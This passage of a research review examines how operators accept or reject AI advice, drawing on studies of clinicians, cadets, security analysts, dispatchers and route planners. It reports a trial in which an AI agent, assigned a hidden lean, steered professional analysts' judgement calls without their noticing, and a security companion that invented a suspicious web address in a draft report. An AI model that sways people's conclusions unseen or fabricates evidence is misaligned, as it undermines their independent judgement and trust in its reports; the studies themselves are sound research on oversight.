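An invented example shows how a better AI can make such a person less accurate. The officer uses six independent and equally informative meter readings to judge whether gas will reach a street, and she is right 84.1% of the time. An AI that sees only one of those readings would be right 65.8% of the time by itself. Its score gives her no new information, but if she adds it to her own at full weight, she counts that reading twice, along with any error in it, and her accuracy falls to 83.0%. After an upgrade, the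 AI sees two of her six readings and would be right 71.8% of the time by itself. She now counts two readings twice, and her accuracy falls further, to 82.7%.

These losses are small. The model's formula implies that a person who gives the AI's evidence no more than full weight can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with deciding alone. Discounting the evidence gives some protection: reducing its weight from full to half raises the overlap above which a weak AI can do harm from one half to three quarters. With a sufficiently strong AI, the person does better than she would alone, but the AI would do better still without her. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds that extra information never hurts a rational decision-maker but can hurt one who misjudges how far the AI's evidence depends on her own.

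Kong and colleagues then estimated the model from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, saw a response from the language model GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The researchers analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers and found that accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Yet the workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that a rational person would have given it.

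The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, so it does not mean that they followed a quarter of the advice. If the AI is 95% likely to be right, the odds are 19 to 1, but a worker using this weight treats them as only about 2.3 to 1. On a question with two possible answers, and with no shared evidence, a worker who is 60% sure of the other answer (1.5 to 1) would still switch to the AI's answer. A worker who is 75% sure (3 to 1) would keep her own, although she should switch.

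Workers adopted GPT-4o's answer in about 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

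The data support the model's account of discounting better than its account of double counting. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The results rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but do not show how well they allowed for it. At the weight these workers gave the AI, someone who ignored overlap completely could do worse with a weak AI than alone only if the overlap exceeded 86%. Overlap may be much higher at a chemical release, where the officer and the AI may depend on the same few gas meters.

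### Confidence in oneself and in the adviser

Operators are much less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 5 before they saw an AI's prediction. When the prediction differed from their answer, they adopted it 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1, and 35.9% of the time if it was 5. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for whether the participant or the AI was right. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only 206 answers from 27 people.

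An operator with no experience of an adviser has to judge it by what others say about it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how such information affects future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

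In most rounds, cadets saw a recommendation after giving their first answer and could then keep that answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

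| Adviser | Answers changed by cadets | Answers changed by the public |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, and this was the only statistically significant difference between kinds of adviser in either group. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in the table, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

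Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible. In this experiment, though, advice from a well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets gained nothing by following it more often.

In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

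They also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more prone to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the percentages for cadets seem to include rounds in which right advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the percentages cover 516. If those rounds are included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected the advice.

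Training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but the groups also differed in other ways. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds and the public scored 52%. The public's score was close to guessing, so they had little reason to defend a first answer. More of the cadets had a technical education, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Average trust in AI was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a trust questionnaire would not have predicted the difference in behaviour.

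### Checking and choosing under time pressure

An operator who is still unsure can look for more evidence if she has time. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds for each decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10.

Checking a recommendation can also take as much time as the recommendation saves. After the engine failure, pilots with AI support decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without it, depending on the kind of support. After the heart attack, recommendations alone saved no time. Zhang and colleagues explain that these pilots had to start with the recommended airport, Casablanca, and verify it. Many pilots who also had warnings throughout the flight had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. The group with both decided 82 seconds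 faster than the group with recommendations alone, although with eight pilots in each group this difference could be due to chance.

A check is most useful when it draws on evidence the AI did not have. Pilots could not have learned about the traffic at Hanover by rereading the table on the tablet, but the researchers told those who said they would ask air traffic control that the airport was running out of room. For the same reason, a radio call to a crew near the bridge would help the officer more than a second look at the map the AI used.

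The choice depends on the stakes as well as on the operator's confidence. Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer to take the heart-attack patient to Faro in Portugal, where they expected better treatment and an easier onward flight, but they all chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support, so the recommendation probably changed few decisions.

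### What people learn from feedback

Experience can teach people to correct for an AI's faults, sometimes within minutes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help them decide. The software counted the AI as right in about half the rounds. Participants learned whether their judgement was correct immediately after each of the 50 rounds.

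Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score:

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate, v, of the probability that it is right:

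log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her general readiness to believe the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its stated confidence. After each round she compares her estimate with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α determines how far she moves. It can differ between b and w, and between rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong. With the overconfident AI, the average values imply that participants took a stated confidence of 60% to mean about a 70% chance of being right at first, and about a 32% chance by the end.

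The reversed scores were harder because people had to learn a negative w. In that condition, 44% of participants got 60% or fewer of their judgements right in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in the other conditions. These low scorers ended with a w near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to interpret it in reverse.

Doctors did much worse in a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy to 90% in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and zero in the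 last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Half the doctors had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's advice, which the researchers expected to help them catch its errors. In the last ten cases, these doctors were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Each group had 24 doctors and scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that judging first makes doctors less accurate, but it does not support the expected benefit.

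The accuracy of the doctors' first answers did not decline significantly over the 40 cases, but from the second set of ten onwards their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. In the last ten cases, the AI's advice contradicted every right first answer and matched every wrong one, so the loss of accuracy came from doctors who switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. The doctors' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third set of ten cases, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy of 96% led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

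The two experiments clearly differ in feedback. Participants who judged the AI's confidence learned after every round whether the AI had been right. Schlicker and colleagues describe no step in which doctors learned the correct diagnosis. The doctors could detect the AI's decline only by trusting their own ears when it contradicted them, and a doctor who is unsure of a heart sound cannot easily tell the AI's mistake from her own.

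Other differences may have mattered too. The participants in the dots experiment only had to judge whether the AI was right, using a confidence score from which an ideal observer could have judged correctly 97% of the time. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was, and its pattern stayed the same for all 50 rounds. The doctors had to make a diagnosis, saw no confidence score, and worked with an AI whose reliability changed every ten cases.

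In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback more directly. Participants answered hard two-choice questions, mainly on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much this record mattered. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, models that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and models that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no evidence that people relied more on the models that had been right.

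Participants relied heavily on the AI in the early conversations and less when feedback revealed mistakes. A lack of feedback alone could therefore explain why so few doctors noticed that the AI was failing, although the participants in these experiments, unlike the doctors, were not experts judging cases in their own field.

Even immediate feedback may not be enough if it concerns the outcome and not the advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw immediately whether each patient recovered, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and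 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

The doctors' choices had made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them received the drug. To discover the error, a doctor would have had to compare the two groups among treated patients and among untreated patients separately. But doctors left an average of only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

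## Why the same people accept advice on one task and reject it on another

An operator's confidence, the time she has and the feedback she gets affect how she treats any advice. They do not fully explain why the officer at the chemical release might readily send a crew down the recommended road and then, ten minutes later, refuse to send the recommended alert. No published study appears to have recorded how often the same operators accept routes, measurement locations and public alerts, so any comparison of the three must be inferred from other work. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare several outputs of one AI system or several steps of one job.

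### Seven possible causes

| Possible cause | Operators should accept advice more readily when | At the chemical release |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | they can verify it without redoing the work | A radio call settles whether the ring road is open, but not where the gas will be in half an hour |
| An answer of their own | they have not yet made up their minds | The officer probably has a road in mind, but perhaps no spot for the next gas reading |
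| Perceived ability | they think the AI is good at this kind of task | Comparing roads looks like calculation, and deciding to shut a district indoors looks like judgement |
| Cost of mistakes | following wrong advice does little harm, or they can undo it | A crew can turn round, but the officer cannot unsend an alert |
| Personal blame | nobody will hold a mistake against them | Few people will ask about a reading that found nothing, and a whole district may ask about a needless alert |
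| Knowledge the AI lacks | the AI has the facts that matter | The officer may know that the school is closed today |
| Feedback | they soon learn whether such advice was right, and it usually was | She learns how long a drive took, but may never learn whether an alert was necessary |

Only perceived ability, which feedback helps shape, counts as trust in Lee and See's sense. An officer can think highly of the gas forecast and still reject the alert because she has information the AI lacks, or because she would be held responsible for the decision.

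Several of these causes would make an officer hesitate over an alert, so a high rejection rate alone would not be enough to tell why officers reject alerts. The consequences of a mistake could also make an officer more likely to accept an alert, if she thinks ignoring a real alert is far worse than responding to a needless one.

### What security analysts kept and what they struck out

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI companion that the researchers built for a university's security operations centre, which investigates possible break-ins to the university's network. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study. Each suspicious event becomes a ticket, which an analyst closes by filing a report under her own name. The companion looked up evidence in the centre's tools and drafted the report, including a verdict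 (benign, uncertain or malicious) and a recommended action. It could not change anything on the network or close a ticket.

The researchers compared the companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets. Six of the more experienced analysts had used the companion, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
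| Content | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that keeping an AI's content and accepting its judgement are separate acts. That seems right, but the gap between the two rates depends partly on how they measured each. They counted content as kept if the analyst used any of the draft's text, but counted a verdict as accepted only if it matched the analyst's. If keeping a draft required at least 95% similarity to the filed report, only 55% of drafts would count as kept.

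The 69% for recommendations, by contrast, overstates how often analysts accepted a proposed action. The companion judged 38 of the tickets benign and recommended no action on them, so analysts had nothing to strike out. They struck out the proposed action on 34 of the other 70 tickets, or nearly half.

The analysts who made those 34 deletions cut the recommendation at the end of the draft but filed the companion's evidence and analysis. The draft's median similarity to the filed report was still 94.2%, compared with 97.2% when analysts kept the recommendation. This suggests that the deletions did not reflect distrust of the draft as a whole.

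Many of the deletions probably reflect local knowledge. The companion labelled 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts deleted its recommendation on 24 of them. They closed 26 of the 40 as benign, and 15 of those 26 involved a web address typical of a service that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that such an address, though suspicious on many company networks, is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. None of the companion's tools could have provided that information.

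Other recommendations were out of date. In two cases the companion correctly labelled an event malicious, but someone had already disabled the user's account or the network had already dropped the traffic. In four more, the companion labelled incoming traffic malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign because the firewall had already blocked it. The analyst had the same evidence as the companion, but seems to have been deciding whether anything was left to do. Similarly, if the AI recommended closing the bridge five minutes after the police had closed it, the officer's log would show a rejection even though she agreed with the advice.

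In one ticket, the companion wrongly reported malware on a computer because the alert cited that malware as background documentation. In another, it invented a suspicious web address that looked real in the draft. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

All 34 deletions made the response milder, and Banstola and colleagues saw no analyst add an action that the companion had not recommended. This could mean that the companion was too cautious for a university network, or that the analysts were too relaxed. The study shows that rejecting a recommendation need not mean distrust, but it doesn't show how many of the rejections were right, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets.

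### Evidence that an analyst can check

The same study offers the best support for the idea that being able to check advice makes people more likely to accept it. At first the companion reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the language model could not make up the way it could make up text.

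Analysts took only three tickets to the companion in the four weeks before the change. Although the companion's investigations stayed the same, analysts took 105 tickets to it in the following two months, and over the last four weeks of the deployment they used it on almost half of the centre's tickets.

However, analysts also gained experience with the companion, the researchers improved the report's layout, and some analysts wrote their own instructions for how it should investigate and report. Drafts produced under an analyst's own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2% to the filed report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Screenshots probably mattered, but the study cannot show how much.

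A screenshot lets the analyst check a claim and gives her something to show a supervisor who reviews the report. Use may therefore have increased both because analysts could check claims and because they felt less exposed to personal blame.

A screenshot can prove that a security service lists an address as dangerous, but not that the analyst should cut off a student's internet access. This may be one reason why the companion's evidence appeared in the final reports more often than its recommended actions did.

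### Three steps in one dispatch room

Emergency dispatchers in Wales drew a similar line between preparing a decision and making it. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied the two-person desk that decides when to send a specialist team, with the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit, to a patient. The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the desk sends its teams to about 15 incidents. Its staff narrow down the calls in three steps:

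1. They choose which calls to open, based on a single line of text in a list.
2. They read the details and choose which calls to interrogate, which can mean listening in and asking the people at the scene questions.
3. They decide whether to dispatch a team.

The desk had no AI system, so staff were judging an imagined one. They were reluctant to have it suggest dispatches. They could ask a colleague why she made a judgement and get an answer in a few words, but they expected an algorithm's explanations to be long and hard to question. They also feared that its evidence would take over their screens while they were busy with a call.

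The staff also doubted that an algorithm would know enough. Records of ambulance crews' skills and equipment are often wrong, but the staff know the crews. They know which hospital is short of beds today and which team started its shift with an equipment problem, and they keep much of this in their heads or on paper. They also listen for background sounds during calls. If a baby is crying during a call about a choking child, the clinician will ask whether that baby is the patient, because crying shows that the child can breathe.

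Staff said they would want an algorithm to show the information behind each step they would have taken themselves. This would make its advice easier to check, but it would also increase the overlap between its evidence and theirs, which Kong and colleagues modelled, and so limit how much the advice could add. Dispatchers might therefore find the least informative advice easiest to accept.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that an AI could help most at the first step, choosing which calls to open, where the information is scant but all in one system and in the same format. The acceptance threshold also favours this step. Opening a call needlessly takes a click and a few seconds, while a good suggestion may identify a critically ill patient. If the benefit of finding such a patient is at least 99 times the harm of opening a call needlessly, the dispatcher should open any call with more than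 a 1% chance of involving one. A wrong suggestion to dispatch is more harmful because it could commit one of a few teams to a patient who does not need it.

Feedback probably also differs between the steps. Clinicians at the desk work shifts in the field too and discuss cases that turned out differently from what they expected, but they are less likely to hear about a patient whose call they never opened. The study cannot separate the effect of feedback from the other causes, because the consequences of mistakes, the ease of checking and the knowledge an AI would lack all change between the first step and the last. The experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers, is better evidence about feedback.

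A survey of fire service personnel comes closer to isolating the effect of the stakes, because it asked the same people about the same task in two situations. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that they trusted self-driving ambulances less for emergency driving than for other journeys, expected less benefit to safety and felt more anxious. But emergency driving is also harder. Respondents mentioned the unpredictable behaviour of other road users and doubted that the vehicle would recognise what was happening, so higher stakes still coincided with lower perceived ability. The survey also concerned vehicles that drive themselves, so respondents had no advice to accept or reject.

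### Clinicians who had already decided

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, separated information from recommendations in an online experiment. Thirty-five clinicians heard spoken reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

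They had no AI support for three of the children. For another three, a display summarised the findings as they heard them and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, at the end of the report, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The researchers analysed 816 decisions after excluding one participant who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. They were 1.26 times as high with information alone, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

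The experiment does not support the conclusion that recommendations help and information does not. The difference between the two kinds of support was not statistically significant, and part of the advantage in cases with recommendations arose before clinicians had seen one. The two displays worked in the same way while the report was still playing, but of the answers clinicians settled on during that time, 64% were right in the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% in the cases with information alone. The researchers also did not find that clinicians were more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong.

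The reason may be that recommendations came too late. In about a third of the decisions that had one, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Those who were still there had often chosen an answer already, and seldom changed it:

| Answer before the recommendation appeared | Recommendation | Changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 51 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 29 |

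By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, this is a relative AI reliance of 0.23 and a relative self-reliance of 0.94. The clinicians stuck to their first answers even more than the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

Clinicians who had not yet answered were more open to wrong advice. Six of them followed an incorrect recommendation and six did not. These numbers are small, and the undecided clinicians may have had harder cases, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that people who already have an answer are less likely to accept advice, whether good or bad. If so, acceptance depends on when the advice arrives as well as on the task. The officer may reject a route that reaches her a minute after she has picked a road, even if she would have accepted it before choosing.

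### Blame for following advice and blame for ignoring it

Afterwards, 18 of the clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some who ignored them thought the recommendations lacked nuance, or objected to having no information about how the system was trained. One surgeon said that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data."

Several participants worried that if they rejected a recommendation in a real emergency, their colleagues might lose confidence in them or a lawyer might ask why they had not followed it. A surgical resident said that junior doctors like her might be afraid to go against the AI because they would assume it was trained on the best standards. Physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues had interviewed while designing the displays raised the same legal concern, especially if the hospital stored the AI's recommendations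 in the patient's record.

In a trial of an AI system for disaster warnings, municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong, according to *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026). The researchers responded by logging each recommendation with its time, data sources and model version. They report that this increased the staff's trust ratings, which averaged 4.4 out of 5.

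Whether personal blame makes operators accept or reject advice therefore depends on which choice they would have to defend. If the officer expects an inquiry only when she disturbs people needlessly, fear of blame will make her reluctant to send alerts. But if her employer logs every recommendation and she rejects an alert shortly before the gas arrives, the log will be evidence against her. A record like the one that reassured the municipal staff could lead her to accept advice she doubts.

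### What people think an AI is good at

Psychologists have studied perceived ability mostly with members of the public. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on how acceptance of algorithmic advice depends on the task. A meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin* (2025) found that people tend to prefer AI to a human when they both think the AI is more capable and see no need for the task to treat someone as an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer the human.

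*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, reached a similar view. In one experiment it describes, people preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face in a photograph and an AI adviser for adding or subtracting numbers. Other studies suggest that people are more receptive to human experts in emotional situations, and that they hold past mistakes against an AI more than against a person. The dispatchers' demand for extremely high reliability fits this last finding.

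By this account, the officer would tend to trust the AI's routes more than its alerts, because an alert seems to require judging how frightened people will behave. But her impression could be wrong. Baines and colleagues point out that some recent systems recognise subtle signs of emotion well, so people's ideas of what AI cannot do may be out of date.

Many of the experiments measure whether people prefer advice from a machine or from a person, but the officer has to choose between the machine's advice and her own plan. She might prefer a colleague's opinion on the alert but accept the AI's because no colleague is free.

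### Following advice that nobody can check

If people accepted only advice they could check, they would resist advice on questions with no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested such questions. All three work or hold a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an AI agent does the work.

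In a study reported in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options, and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it. They could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and they could study all of the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme. The other two choices were which statistical method to use and whether to give larger producers more weight.

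A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The agent's preference also raised by 53 percentage points the probability that an analyst would abandon a side she had already taken. The analysts may have held their first answers less firmly than the clinicians in the injured-children experiment because their agent could argue its case, while the clinicians saw a brief message on a display and had a few seconds to consider it.

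The strict version of the checking hypothesis therefore fails. No screenshot or calculation could have shown that yield per hectare was the right measure, because both measures were defensible and neither was the only right one. The result is still consistent with a weaker version, since the analysts could examine the agent's reasons and see that they made sense. Following the agent to a defensible option was not over-reliance as researchers usually define it, and nobody tested whether the analysts would have followed it to an indefensible one.

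The result also seems to conflict with Castelo and colleagues' finding that people avoid algorithms on subjective tasks, but it may not. Choosing a statistical method requires judgement but looks technical, and how people perceive a task may matter more than whether it has a right answer. Castelo and colleagues also published their work years before AI agents could do an analyst's job and argue about it.

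Several of the other causes would predict high acceptance here. The cooperative was fictional, so a poor choice would hurt no one and the analyst would not be held responsible for it. The agent had access to the same data as the analyst, who had no long experience with these farms to weigh against its advice. The trial did not vary any of these conditions, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

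The agent's lean had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Yet knowing only which sides the agent had taken on the four earlier choices was enough to predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier choices.

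When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the late registration is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 percentage points on the analytical choices.

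If people cannot tell how far an AI has influenced them, their accounts of why they accept or reject its advice may be unreliable. Much of the evidence about the dispatchers' and clinicians' reasons comes from such accounts. Records of what people did, such as the security tickets, are better evidence of behaviour, but researchers still have to guess at the motives.

The officer could be influenced in the same way as the analysts. Suppose nobody has measured how fast the chlorine is escaping, and both a slow and a fast leak are reasonable assumptions. The AI argues for the fast leak, and she agrees because she has no figure of her own and the choice seems technical. The forecast then shows dangerous gas reaching the district, and the AI recommends an alert. She may examine that recommendation carefully, call the crew nearest the school and decide for herself to send the alert, but the AI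 would have recommended no alert if she had assumed the slow leak.

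## Advice on routes and manoeuvres

Some serious errors in a recommended route lie in the data and aims used to calculate it, which the line on the map doesn't show. The route still looks like the easiest of the officer's three kinds of advice to check, because she knows the town and a crew will report within minutes whether the road was passable.

### How a system chooses a route

A routing system treats a road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Pollard (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing*, describes one for a coal mine, where the points are positions a vehicle can occupy and the links are the movements it may make. In the officer's town, the points would be junctions and the links stretches of road. Each link has a numerical weight. Traffic or a hazard raises the weight, and a blockage removes the link. The system's objective determines which factors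 count towards the weight and by how much. A typical system returns the route with the lowest total weight.

Suppose the officer's system weighs driving time against exposure to chlorine:

cost = minutes of driving + k × minutes in gas

The bridge takes 6 minutes, 3 of them in thin gas, and the ring road takes 11 minutes in clean air. The system adds k minutes to a route's total for each minute spent in thin gas, then recommends the route with the lower total. If k is 1, the bridge's total is 9 and the system recommends it. If k is 2, the bridge's total is 12 and the system recommends the ring road. Somebody chose k long before the tank split, and the officer's screen shows only the recommended route.

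A ship's planner has to generate its own options because open water has no roads. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that predicts where each of a set of changes in course and speed would take the ship. It scores each option on seven penalties, which cover collision risk, breaches of the international collision rules, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed. It proposes the option with the lowest total, and a human supervisor either approves it or takes over the ship.

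### What the operator sees and what stays hidden

The officer can see at once how long a route is, whether it uses roads she knows, and whether it crosses an obvious obstacle, such as the gas cloud on the same map. She may not be able to see how old the information about a closure is. If the police closed the bridge five minutes ago and the system has not been updated, it may send a crew to a barrier, and the crew will report the mistake. The error can last much longer if the bridge has reopened but the system still lists it as closed, because crews will take the ring road and arrive safely, and nobody will have reason to suspect that a faster road was open.

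A wrong objective is even harder to notice, because every fact on the map may be correct. For example, a system built for ordinary traffic may recommend the quickest route when the officer needs one that keeps the road to the hospital clear for ambulances.

Seafarers also worry about faulty inputs. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people on an assistant for avoiding collisions. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents mentioned failed sensors, jamming and false GPS signals. If a planner has the wrong position for the ship, it can recommend a dangerous turn even if its calculations are correct.

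The options the system compared may also not include the best one. Jose and colleagues showed four experienced deck officers videos of four simulated encounters, each with a proposed manoeuvre and an explanation. All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single vessel. When two vessels approached head-on, three of the four declined because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The planner could not have proposed this because it could not negotiate.

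### Drivers who leave the computed route

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that delivery drivers often deviate from the routes computed for them. In 2021 Amazon released real delivery requests and the routes its drivers had taken, and challenged researchers to predict how an expert driver would order the stops. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), an entry in that contest, cites Amazon's announcement that drivers frequently deviate from the computed routes they receive. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) cites delivery managers who report the same behaviour.

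Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from these reports, because Amazon did not release the computed routes. The contest also scored entries by how closely they matched the routes drivers took, so it could not show which departures from the computed routes were improvements.

*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) attributes drivers' departures from planned routes to their knowledge of local conditions, which is hard to include in a model that minimises time or distance. If so, many departures correct for a model that optimises the wrong objective. But drivers also have preferences, and a record of where a van went does not show whether the driver avoided a street because they knew it was impassable or because they disliked it.

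Interviews and surveys can at least reveal the reasons drivers give for rejecting a route. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019), drivers mostly from the Philippines and Japan left recommended routes that were unfamiliar, impractical or seemed unsuitable for driving, and also when the app's information didn't match what they saw on the road. Such a mismatch is good evidence that the map is outdated. Unfamiliarity is weaker evidence against a route, because a system is most useful when it finds a good road the driver doesn't know.

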